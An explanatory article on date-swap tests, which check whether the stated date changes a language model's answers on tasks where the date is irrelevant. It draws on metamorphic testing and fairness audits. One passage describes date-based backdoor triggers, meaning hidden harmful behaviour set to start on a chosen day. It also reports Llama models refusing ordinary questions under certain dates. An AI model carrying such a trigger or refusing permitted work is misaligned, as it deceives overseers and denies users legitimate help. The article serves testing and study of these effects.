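# Date-swap tests of language models on tasks where the date should not matter

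## What is a date-swap test, and why run one?

A date-swap test checks whether the date changes a language model's answers on tasks where it should not matter, such as arithmetic, coding or rewriting. The tester sends the model two prompts that are identical except for the stated date and compares the answers. Models often receive the current date along with the user's question, even when the user has not mentioned it, so the same sum asked in February and in November can reach the model as two slightly different texts.

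Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, report one such pair. They gave Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, the same multiple-choice question, word for word, with two different stated dates. The question was whether the polynomial x² − 12 satisfies Eisenstein's criterion, a standard way to show that a polynomial does not factor. The criterion requires a prime number that divides every coefficient except the leading one and whose square does not divide the constant term. Here 3 works, because 3 divides 12 and 9 does not. With 10 February 2025 as the stated date, the model named 3 and chose the right option. With 25 November 2025, it said that both 2 and 3 qualify, although 2 does not because 4 divides 12. It also added a nonexistent rule that the prime must be unique, and chose a wrong option.

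A flip is a test item that a model answers correctly under one date and wrongly under the other. All six models in the study produced flips. Between two plausible dates, meaning dates on which the model could be in use, the median flip rate was 6.6% of items. The researchers could attribute the flips to the date with some confidence, because repeating a run with the same date and set-up reproduced every answer exactly.

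A tester can compare whether the answers are correct, whether the model refuses, which of two answers a judge prefers, or whether the wording is identical. The choice matters because wording changes far more often than correctness does, and two different rewrites of a paragraph may both be good. An arithmetic question has one right answer, so the result is less open to dispute.

### How a date gets into the prompt

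Software usually places other text before a user's question when sending it to a model. The main part of this text is the system prompt, which contains instructions and background that users of a finished product don't normally see. A developer can write a date there by hand. In *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026), the whole system prompt for most tasks was a line beginning "Current date:", with the date set to each day of 2024.

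More often nobody writes the date at all. An open model, one that anyone can download and run, comes with a chat template, a piece of code that turns a conversation into the single text the model reads. Many templates look up the computer's clock at the moment of the request and print the result near the top of that text. The formats differ from one developer to the next:

| Model | How 10 February 2025 would appear | Where the date comes from |
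|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Today Date: 10 Feb 2025 | the computer's clock |
| Mistral Small 3 | The current date is 2025-02-10. | the clock, unless the developer supplies a system message |
| gpt-oss | Current date: 2025-02-10 | the computer's clock |
| Llama 3.1 | Today Date: 26 Jul 2024 | a fixed default, unless the caller passes a date |

In each case, the model's knowledge cutoff, which is when its training data is supposed to end, appears near the first date. Meta's prompt guide for Llama 3.1, which also covers Llama 3.2, gives December 2023 as the cutoff. OpenAI gives June 2024 for gpt-oss, its family of open models, and advises developers to follow the prescribed format as closely as possible. Mistral AI puts both dates in a short paragraph that also tells the model its name and maker.

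Unlike the other templates, Llama 3.1's does not read the clock, so a test run in 2026 that leaves the date setting unchanged still gives the model a July 2024 date. Users discovered the date lines largely by accident. One user, yuchenlin, compared the template before and after an update and found that the new version added a cutoff date and today's date to every prompt, as described in *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. After Llama 3.2 came out, a member of Meta's team told rstaruch in *Apply chat template function strange behaviour* that the newer template takes today's date automatically. Another user in that discussion was still getting 26 July 2024 in November, probably because of an old software library. The Llama 3.2 template uses the same fixed date as Llama 3.1's when its library has no clock function.

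When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can add the date to the prompt at a point the developer does not control. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, and got the correct date without having supplied it. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, he got the correct date in French. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw the same thing with Qwen3, an open model whose template contains no date. When they reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, it gave the day's date with an empty system prompt and no internet access, so the provider must have added it.

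A date that the provider adds to the prompt can spoil a test. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer told several models to behave as though the date were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 gave that date, but GPT-5 mini gave 12 February. Users in a later thread, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, describe a similar permanent prompt for GPT-5.4, though their evidence is mostly the model's output about its own prompt. Practice also varies within one company. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude website and mobile apps use a system prompt to supply the current date at the start of every conversation, but updates to that prompt do not apply to the API.

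### Why one token can change a long answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a word, part of a word, or a digit. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given everything before it. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. For an answer to a question, each step can be written as

P(next token | system prompt with its date, question, answer so far)

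The model conditions on the date when it predicts each word of its answer. Training may have taught it to give the date almost no weight in an algebra problem, but a small influence could remain.

The number of tokens that a date swap changes depends on the date format. Llama 3.2 represents the day as one token, so changing 10 February to 12 February changes one token in the prompt. Mistral Small represents each digit of the date as a separate token, so changing 2025-02-10 to 2025-11-25 changes four.

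Greedy decoding, the simplest way to pick the next token, always takes the most probable one. It involves no chance, but it can turn a small difference in probability into a large difference in the text. Suppose that partway through a calculation, one token has a probability of 41% and the next most probable has 40%. If changing the date lowers the first by one percentage point and raises the second by one, the model picks the second token instead, and every later step builds on that choice.

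In one example from Zahran and colleagues, the task is to find the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 equals 0. With 10 February 2025 in the prompt, the small Llama 3.2 model worked out 1² + 1 as 2, which is not 0, so it concluded that there are no zeros. With 12 February, it wrote 0 instead of 2 and correctly concluded that 1 is a zero.

Near-ties of this kind seem to account for much of the change in answers. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the questions on which a model's choice stayed the same across all the 2024 dates with those on which it changed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave its chosen option an average probability of 84% on the stable questions and 42% on the others. The pattern holds for all nine of their models, but near-ties are not a complete explanation,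 since the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged 89% even on the questions where its answer changed.

Longer answers give the date more chances to affect the result. In the standard MMLU set-up, the researchers read off the probabilities of the letters A to D for a single token, without letting the model write anything. When they had the same Llama model reason step by step first, its accuracy varied more from date to date, though they had expected it to vary less. They attribute this to the date affecting the opening words of the reasoning, which then affect the later steps.

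The other common way to pick tokens is sampling, in which the software draws at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. Under sampling, identical prompts can produce different answers, so a careless tester could mistake random variation for an effect of the date. There are two easy ways to avoid this. Zahran and colleagues decoded greedily. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept each model's usual sampling settings for long answers but fixed the random seed, the number that determines the draws. In both studies, repeat runs with the same date were then identical.

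Even with greedy decoding, the batch size (the number of prompts a computer processes together) can affect the answer. Changing it can slightly change how numbers are rounded, and a rounding difference can tip a near-tie just as a date can. A tester who changes the date and the batch size at once cannot tell which one changed the answer.

### Three explanations of a difference

If repeat runs at a fixed date agree but the answers under two dates still differ, the date may have been relevant after all. The developer who posted on OpenAI's forum was testing an agent that had to read search results from a particular day and choose the best next date for an appointment. An agent that picked the same appointment whatever the current date was would be broken. A test set can also accidentally include less obvious cases, such as a word problem that gives a year of birth and asks how old the person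 is. If relevance explains the difference, the fault is in the test rather than the model, and the tester should remove the item or write a separate correct answer for each date.

The model may also be unstable under any small edit, including a change of date. There is good evidence that this explains much of the effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried six wordings of the system prompt on Llama 3.1, including an empty one and "You are a helpful assistant". The standard deviation of its MMLU accuracy was 0.78% of the mean, the same as across the dates of 2024. Changing the user's stated location had an effect of similar size. Zahran and colleagues do not claim that the date disrupts a model more than other harmless text in the same position. If the instability is this general, it makes sense to fix the date, report it, and average results over several harmless variations of the prompt,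 and it isn't worth investigating what is special about a particular date such as 25 November.

The remaining explanation is trigger-like dependence, which is a consistent change in behaviour that appears at particular dates and that the task gives no reason for. The tester should not average this away, because a good overall score could hide a serious failure on a few dates. The tester has to find out which dates are involved, check that the change recurs across many items, and look for its origin in the training data or the template. The change may occur without anyone having planted it. Zahran and colleagues found that two Llama models refused many ordinary questions under certain remote dates, including 1 July 1963 and 17 January 3846, although the researchers had planted no trigger in either model.

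The two answers about Eisenstein's criterion could come from general instability or from trigger-like dependence, and one pair is not enough to tell which. They cannot come from the date's relevance, because x² − 12 satisfies the criterion on any date. This is why the test uses date-irrelevant tasks, whose set of acceptable answers is the same whatever current date the prompt states. On these tasks, a change from right to wrong is always an error, so the tester has two explanations to separate instead of three. If the answer changed on a question about tax deadlines, the tester would first have to establish the right answer for each date.

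Safety researchers care about separating them because of backdoor triggers. A backdoor trigger is a feature of a prompt that someone has trained a model to respond to with hidden and usually harmful behaviour, while it acts normally otherwise. A date can be such a trigger, and because software inserts dates automatically, the behaviour could begin on a chosen day without anyone typing anything unusual.

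People who run benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models, also want a score to come out the same when someone else repeats the work. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the stated date from 26 to 27 June 2024 on the MMLU benchmark, the two leading models swapped places. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation tools and leaderboards and found that none sets a fixed date by default. They also read sixteen accepted conference papers whose experiments used a model with a template that inserts the current date. Thirteen of the papers name the type of graphics processor, but none gives the date in the prompt.

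## What does the test take from metamorphic testing of software?

A date-swap test is a form of metamorphic testing, which software engineers developed for programs whose correct output is hard to determine. The tester changes a program's input in a known way and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. The date-swap test takes from this work its basic comparison, ways to handle programs that don't give exact answers, and a good deal of evidence about false alarms.

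### The oracle problem

An ordinary software test compares a program's output with the right answer. The tester therefore needs an oracle, which is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. For many programs, no oracle exists or using one is impractical, which is known as the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, gave the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. A tester can easily check that the route exists, but in a large network it is hard to check that there is no shorter one.

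Tsong Yueh Chen and his co-authors suggested running the program again from B to A. If every link has the same length both ways, the shortest route from B to A must be as long as the shortest route from A to B. Two different lengths prove that the program is wrong, even though the tester still doesn't know the right length. The check does not work in a network with one-way links, so the tester has to know that the links are the same both ways before relying on it. Similarly, in a date-swap test, the tester has to know that the date is irrelevant to the task.

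The 1998 report was mainly about using tests that a program had already passed to create new ones. In one example, a search program has a bug that makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of a list. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly finds 25 in sixth place. But when the tester then searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, the program finds neither. Similarly, a question that a model has answered correctly under one date is worth asking again under another.

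Giramata, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models*, explain the method with a program that computes cosines. Any correct program must satisfy

cos(x) = cos(2π − x)

For x = 1, the second angle, 2π − x, is about 5.283, and the program should return about 0.540 for both angles. If it returns 0.540 for one and 0.520 for the other, at least one output is wrong, and the tester can tell this without a table of cosines. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a program that doubled every angle by mistake would return cos(2x) both times and pass. The tester would need another rule to catch that error, such as cos(x + π) = −cos(x).

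### The date swap as a metamorphic relation

A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication, which for two inputs is

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the program and x₁ is the source input, which the tester starts with. The tester applies an input transformation to x₁ to make the follow-up input, x₂. If the inputs satisfy the input relation Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the output relation Rₒ. In the cosine example, the transformation replaces x with 2π − x and the output relation is equality. *DeepRoad* (2018), a paper on testing driving software, uses an example with a different output relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), where the second output should be the first with its sign reversed.

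In a survey of the field, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, divide a test into four steps: choose the source input, transform it, run the program on both inputs, and check the relation. For a date swap, the source input is a pair (d, q), where d is the stated date and q is everything else in the prompt. The transformation changes only the date:

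(d, q) → (d′, q)

The output relation depends on the task.

| Task | What the tester takes from each answer | Output relation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | the final number, n | n(d, q) = n(d′, q) |
| Coding | the set of unit tests that the code passes, T | T(d, q) = T(d′, q) |
| Rewriting | a style rating from 1 to 5, r | r(d, q) and r(d′, q) differ by at most δ |

A unit test runs the code on one input and checks the result. The coding relation compares which tests pass, because two programs that each pass eight of ten tests may fail on different inputs. In the rewriting relation, δ is the equivalence margin, the largest difference the tester decides in advance to treat as unimportant.

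Only the arithmetic relation needs no oracle. Unit tests contain expected results that someone had to work out, and a style rating needs a judge. If the judge is a language model, its ratings may vary too.

### When exact equality is too strict

Exact equality is too strict when a program's output varies between identical runs, as a language model's can, or when a task has a range of acceptable outputs.

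Guderlei and Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing for programs with random output. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, lists it as a technique for non-deterministic programs that lack oracles. The tester runs the original input and the changed input many times each, then uses a hypothesis test to decide whether the two sets of outputs are compatible with the metamorphic relation. For a date swap, the relation changes from "the outputs are equal" to "the outputs have the same distribution".

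Suppose a model answers "12" to a question in 90 of 100 runs under one date and in 84 of 100 under another. A standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.21, so if the date had no effect, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five. If the counts were 90 and 70, the p-value would be about 0.0004, and chance would be a poor explanation. The method needs many runs, and *Testing Scientific Software* warns that a statistical oracle can decide wrongly. A tester who applied a 5% threshold separately to 1,000 questions would expect about 50 false alarms even if the date had no effect on any of them.

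The other repair is to relax the relation by adding a tolerance. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, tested neural networks that choose a car's steering angle from camera images. They altered the images, for instance by adding rain or fog, on the principle that the car should still steer in roughly the same way. Requiring identical angles would produce many false alarms, because a car can safely steer a little differently, but a very loose rule would miss real errors. They settled on

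(human label − output on the altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and the tester sets λ. If the MSE is 4 (a typical error of 2 degrees) and λ is also 4, the rule accepts any angle within 4 degrees of the label.

The rule ties the tolerance to the errors the network already makes, which is sensible for date swaps too. But it needs a human label for every image, so it loses the main advantage of metamorphic testing. The images that broke the rule had a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their originals. Part of that gap arises because the rule selects images with large errors.

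Tian and colleagues also found that some alterations change the right answer. For example, the correct steering angle may be quite different after a large rotation of the image. They therefore reported bugs only for the kinds of alteration that left the network's overall error close to its original level. Filtering this way would be a mistake in a date-swap test. If a model did badly on everything under one particular date, the tester would discard that date as an invalid alteration and lose the most important result. The tester has to establish that the date is irrelevant by examining the task, not the model's scores.

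Testers can combine a tolerance with a hypothesis test. In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022), a follow-up case fails if its result deviates from the expected relation by more than a threshold. The paper then uses a hypothesis test to judge whether follow-up cases pass with a probability of at least some value θ. For date swaps, the tester could ask the same question under 299 randomly chosen dates. If the answer never changed, the tester could say with 95% confidence that it is stable on at least 99% of dates. But a model whose answer changed on one day a year would also meet that standard, so the method is better for detecting general instability than for finding a single bad date.

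### From software to language models

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted metamorphic testing to language software in a tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests, which they modelled on metamorphic tests, change the input in a way that should leave the prediction the same. In one set, they replaced place names in tweets about airlines and checked whether the software's rating of each tweet as positive or negative stayed the same. They tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The failure rate ranged from 6.4% for RoBERTa to 20.8% for Google's service. Swapping people's names, an edit that tests of counterfactual fairness also use, gave failure rates from 2.4% to 15.1%.

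A date-swap test is an invariance test that changes the date instead of a name. Ribeiro and colleagues could compare outputs easily because the software they tested classified each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. A chat model can express the same answer in many ways, so the comparison itself becomes a source of error.

The 2025 study by Cho and colleagues shows how large that error can be. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that defined metamorphic relations for language tasks, and compiled a catalogue of 191 relations from them. They built a tool, LLMorph, to run 36 of these relations on GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, an open model. The four tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two people or things in a text are related. In total they ran 561,267 test groups,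 each with a source input and its follow-up.

On average, the relation failed in 18% of groups. The failure rate varied far more by relation, from 0% to 80%, than by model, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. Some of the edits were about as trivial as a change of date. Adding spaces to the text broke the relation in 12% of groups, and adding an unrelated sentence at the end broke it in 11%. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example from GPT-4o. The model had to say, from a one-sentence passage, which geological features glaciers form. The passage did not contain the answer, and the model correctly replied "unknown". With extra spaces in the passage, it answered "cirque", which the passage describes as the place where a glacier forms.

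### False violations

The failure rates include false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. They picked three violations from each combination of model, task and relation so that rare kinds of failure counted as much as common ones. The 62% is therefore not an estimate for all the violations in the study. In the 2026 paper they put the share of false alarms at 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

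The most common cause was a transformation that changed too much or too little. One edit, meant to add a harmless spelling mistake, made a question about Chile hard to understand by turning "capital" into "apitpul". Synonyms also caused trouble, because the same edit can be valid for one output relation and invalid for another. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review should not change a positive label, but it can reasonably raise a numerical sentiment score.

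Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. LLMorph used a separate language model to score how similar two answers were in meaning, and by default treated them as equivalent if the score was above 0.8. It sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a paraphrase. It also counted "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, though both are true. For numerical outputs, LLMorph allowed a difference of 0.1. That may be reasonable for a sentiment score, but in an arithmetic test it would let 2.05 pass as equal to 2.

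Some violations were unstable. Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 groups that had failed nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, although 62% failed in at least six. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern for their method. It matters more for date swaps, where the effects may amount to a few percent of items, because a pair that disagrees in only three of ten runs is weak evidence that the date affected the output. They also did not rerun the groups that had passed, so nobody knows how many of those would have failed on another try.

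A failure that recurs can still be a false alarm. Of the false alarms caused by a bad transformation, 46% recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. If an edit changes the question, the model will rightly keep giving a different answer. The same would happen with a date swap on a question that depends on the date in some hidden way.

More recent work tries to remove bad edits before counting failures. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tested small models trained to classify text. They used a second model to estimate the probability that the edited text follows from the original, and the probability that the original follows from the edited text. They needed both because a text with a detail removed still follows from the original, but the original does not follow from it. They kept an edit only if the lower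 of the two probabilities was above 0.08 and the edit passed a fluency check, which rejected edits that made the text much less natural.

When the researchers deleted influential words from film reviews, one model, DistilBERT, appeared to fail on 17.57% of the edited texts, but the two checks reduced that figure to 1.71%. Human judges agreed that 94.7% of the edits accepted by the meaning check kept the original label, though the check also rejected many edits that the judges considered valid.

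Chen and Besenk chose the 0.08 threshold by looking at how many failures remained at different settings, and they acknowledge that this may introduce bias. One of their illustrative edits turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This edit scores well enough to pass both checks, but few readers would say it preserves the sentiment.

### Why a date swap is cleaner than a paraphrase

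Cho and colleagues contrast language edits with exact relations such as x² = (−x)². There is only one way to change the sign of a number, so a false alarm must mean that the relation itself is wrong. An instruction such as "replace keywords with unrelated terms" leaves much more room for error. A date swap is closer to the mathematical case. A short script can replace 10 February with 12 February in every prompt without changing anything else, so nobody has to judge whether the edit went too far. If the output is a single number, comparing outputs also leaves little room for error.

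A date swap changes the meaning of the prompt. "Today is 10 February" and "today is 12 February" contradict each other, so a check like Chen and Besenk's ought to reject the edit. The test is still valid because the date has no bearing on the task, though comparing the two prompts cannot establish this.

LLMorph's failure rates are also a poor guide to the rates to expect from a date swap. Cho and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and changed the text the model had to work on, while a date swap changes only the material around that text.

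Like other metamorphic tests, a date-swap test can miss errors when a model is consistently wrong. The datasets in the LLMorph study came with answers, so Cho and colleagues could check how often this happened. In about 27% of all groups, the relation held although the answer to the source input was wrong. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the relation flagged only about 10 of every 37 wrong answers. In about 11% of groups, the source answer was right but the relation failed, and an ordinary test on the source input alone would have found no problem.

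Cho and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of test by running the metamorphic test on a large amount of unlabelled text, then having people write correct answers for the inputs that fail. A company could do this with date swaps on its users' real questions, for which no answer key exists. Until someone supplies the answers, the test can count only disagreements, and some of those are not flips. If a model answers 12 under one date and 13 under another, and the right answer is 14, the relation has failed but the model was wrong both times.

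## What does it take from counterfactual tests of fairness?

A date-swap test also resembles tests for discrimination, which check whether a decision about someone changes when only the person's race, sex or name changes. Researchers in this field have found ways to score such pairs, handle legitimate changes in the answer, and separate the effect of one particular edit from the effect of any edit.

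### Paired audits

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known paired audit in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up CVs, each randomly given a name that sounded White, such as Emily or Greg, or Black, such as Lakisha or Jamal. CVs with White-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding names about one for every 15. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) attributes the design's influence to holding qualifications constant while changing the name.

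An employer would notice the same CV arriving under two names, so the experiment could compare only average callback rates. With software, a tester can submit both versions separately and compare the two decisions. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) automated this with a tool called Themis. The tester describes what a valid input looks like, and Themis generates inputs, changes only the protected attribute in each, and records whether the output changes. The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs for which it does. Like a metamorphic test, this method needs no known correct answers. Giramata and colleagues use metamorphic relations to look for bias in language models.

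The causal discrimination score can reveal discrimination that doesn't show up in group averages. Suppose a program gives loans to members of one group only if they earn more than £50,000, and to members of another only if they don't. If half of each group earns more than £50,000, the program approves 50% of each group and looks fair. But changing an applicant's group always reverses the decision, so the score is 100%.

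In the same way, a model that scores 80% under both a February and a November date shows no difference in accuracy, but it may get different questions right each time. The flip rate detects this. It is similar to the causal discrimination score, except that the score also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. With more than two dates, the causal discrimination score counts a question if any two dates give different outputs, so adding dates can never lower it.

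### Changing a word and changing the world

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, gave a formal definition of what these audits try to measure. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group:

P(Ŷₐ = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the protected attribute, x is the rest of the person's record, and Ŷₐ′ is the prediction the system would have made if the attribute had been a′. Both sides describe the same person, whose actual attribute is a. To compute the right-hand side, the tester needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about what causes what. The tester uses the record to estimate background factors that the attribute does not affect, sets the attribute to a′, recomputes everything the attribute affects, and runs the prediction again.

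A name swap leaves out this recomputing. If Emily had been Black, she might have grown up in a different neighbourhood and gone to a different school, and her CV would show it. Changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" leaves the rest of the CV as it was. A program that ignored names but marked applicants down for their postcode would pass the name swap, yet it could still violate counterfactual fairness.

There is a similar gap for dates if the tester wants to know what would have happened on another day. In November a student might have asked a different question, and the company might have updated the model. A date-swap test has a narrower aim, which is to find out what the model would have answered if only the date line had been different. When software writes the line, the tester can find this out directly by editing the text. The clock determines the date line and the user determines the question,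 so a different clock reading would have changed the line but not the question, and the tester has nothing to recompute.

This is no longer true if the clock also affects other parts of the prompt, such as a file's timestamp or a set of search results. Changing only the date line could then produce a prompt that the software would never send.

Names have a further problem that dates mostly avoid. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* that a name can suggest age, class and region as well as race and gender. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) adds that a model may represent two names differently, so a test meant to compare people may partly compare names. A date line states the date outright, and for Mistral Small, two dates in the same numerical format also have the same number of tokens.

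However, even a date swap changes more than the date. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because it changes both the intended variable and the text that expresses it. Replacing 2025-02-10 with 2025-11-25 moves the date to November, but it also puts four different digits near the top of the prompt, and either change could affect the answer. One remedy is to repeat the test with the same two dates in another format, such as "10 February 2025". Any difference in the answers should remain if the date itself caused it, but may disappear if those particular digits did.

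### When a change in the answer is legitimate

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, applied the idea to software that scores comments for toxicity. Such software might rate "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. Their measure, counterfactual token fairness, swaps the word that names a group and requires the two scores to be close:

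|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here x is a comment, x′ is a copy with the word swapped, f is the toxicity score and ε is the tolerance. The average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs measures how much swapping the word changes the score.

For dates, f could be the probability that the model answers a question correctly. Suppose a date swap raises this probability by 10 percentage points on one question, lowers it by 10 on another and raises it by 1 on a third. The average absolute change is 7 points, although the average change is only about 0.3. The average absolute change also includes changes too small to alter the answer. Yang and colleagues point out that a fall in probability from 95% to 85% is a real change in the model's output, but a flip rate does not count it.

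The rule should not apply to every pair. "That's so gay" uses "gay" as an insult, but "That's so straight" is not an insult, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected these pairs mainly among toxic comments, so in one version of their training method they enforced the rule only on comments that people had labelled non-toxic.

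An equivalent for dates is a request to rewrite "our sale ends in three days" with a calendar date. The right answer is 13 February if today is 10 February, and 15 February if today is 12 February. Some cases are harder to notice because the answer changes only between certain dates. The answer to "What year comes after this one?" is the same on 10 and 12 February but changes at New Year, so a tester who tried only the two February dates might wrongly conclude that the date doesn't matter.

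Sometimes an attribute may legitimately affect part of a decision but not the rest. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, discuss admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower overall acceptance rate partly because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. There are two routes by which gender could affect the decision:

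gender → choice of department → decision

gender → decision

Someone who considers the choice of department an acceptable influence can treat it as a resolving variable, one through which an attribute such as gender may affect the decision without discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues call it unresolved discrimination when gender can also affect the decision by a route that no resolving variable blocks. Which variables are resolving is a judgement that the data cannot settle, and people may disagree about it.

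In a coding task, the date could change a comment at the top of the program, such as "Last updated: 10 February 2025". A tester can treat this comment as a resolving variable, replace it with a placeholder in both programs, and compare the rest. If the two programs then give different results for the same input, the comment does not explain the difference. The tester should decide which parts to replace before seeing the outputs, because almost any difference can look acceptable afterwards.

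Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, use a similar replacement when training models to give equally good answers to prompts that differ only in race or gender. Before comparing two answers, they rewrite one so that both refer to the same kind of person, for example by changing "she" to "he". They also score both answers under the same prompt, because the scoring model gave an identical answer a higher score when the prompt identified someone as white or male. A date-swap test that uses a language model as a judge has the same weakness. The judge's template may insert a date, so the tester should give the judge the same date for both answers.

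### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, extended the idea from protected attributes to anything that should not affect a prediction. Let Z be the irrelevant factor, and let X(z) be the input that would have occurred if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

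f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, ignoring cases with zero probability. When Z is a protected attribute, this is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. In a date-swap test, Z is the stated date, X(z) is the prompt with that date in it, and f is the output or whatever the tester measures from it.

Researchers usually have only one version of each input. A collection of film reviews, for example, does not include what each reviewer would have written about a film of another genre. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. These patterns depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

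The first example is a program that predicts a star rating from the text of a film review, where the prediction should not depend on the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion causes the text. If 80% of the comedies in the data have good ratings but only 40% of the horror films do, an accurate and invariant program will predict good ratings more often for comedies, because the reviews really are better. The right check is whether its predictions f(X) are statistically independent of genre Z among reviews with the same true star rating Y, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

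Consider a program that predicts from a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. Here the text causes the votes, and the irrelevant factor is whether the review is positive. Suppose book reviews tend to be more positive and their readers vote more generously. An invariant program's predictions should then be independent of positivity overall, f(X) ⊥ Z, but not necessarily among reviews with equal votes. A negative review is less likely to be about a book, so if it got as many votes as a positive one, its content was probably better, and even an invariant program should tend to score it higher. The pattern changes again if the link between positivity and votes comes from how someone selected the data.

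Using the wrong pattern gives worse results in practice. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews, turning "the" into "thexxxxx", so that this meaningless marking correlated with the review's score. They then trained models with a penalty for violating one of the two patterns and tested them by switching the marking. At best, the predicted label changed in 1.4% of reviews with the right penalty and 2.8% with the wrong one. Strong versions of the wrong penalty also made the models less accurate.

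The experiment suggests one way a model could come to depend on an irrelevant date. If training conversations with December dates happened to contain shorter answers, the model could learn to write shorter answers whenever the date line shows a December date. This could happen without anyone intending it, even though the month is no reason to shorten an answer.

The theory also explains why a company should not rely on its records to test for date effects. Suppose the company compares a model's answers from February with those from May, when many students are preparing for exams. The answers will differ because the questions differ, even if the model ignores the date. Veitch and colleagues' patterns rest on the assumption that the part of the input the date does not affect is also statistically independent of the date, and exam season breaks this assumption. Even where the assumption holds,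 a predictor can show the right pattern without being invariant to the date. A date-swap test avoids both problems because the tester creates two versions of each prompt that differ only in the date and compares the model's answers.

### Comparing one swap with another

As with dates, some answers that change after a name swap might have changed after any small edit. Some researchers therefore also swap names within a group. If replacing one Black woman's name with another changes as many decisions as replacing it with a man's name, the number of changes is poor evidence of gender bias.

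Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, made this comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model. They took 9,368 cases from the records of a Boston hospital's emergency department, gave the patients invented first names, and asked the model to rate each case from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They left out of the comparison 22 cases, such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, in which changing the patient's sex would make no medical sense. For the other 9,346, they compared the original rating with the rating after each change:

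| What changed | Ratings that changed | Ratio of changes against women to changes against men |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, within the same gender and race | 9.9% | 1.02 |

In the first two rows, a change is counted as against women if the female version of the case received the less urgent rating. The third row has no male and female versions to compare, so its ratio shows only that neither direction of change was noticeably more common.

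Changing both name and gender altered only 2.1 percentage points more ratings than changing the name within a group. The direction of the changes is much stronger evidence of bias. When both name and gender changed, about 68% of the changes went against women, whereas random instability should have split them about evenly.

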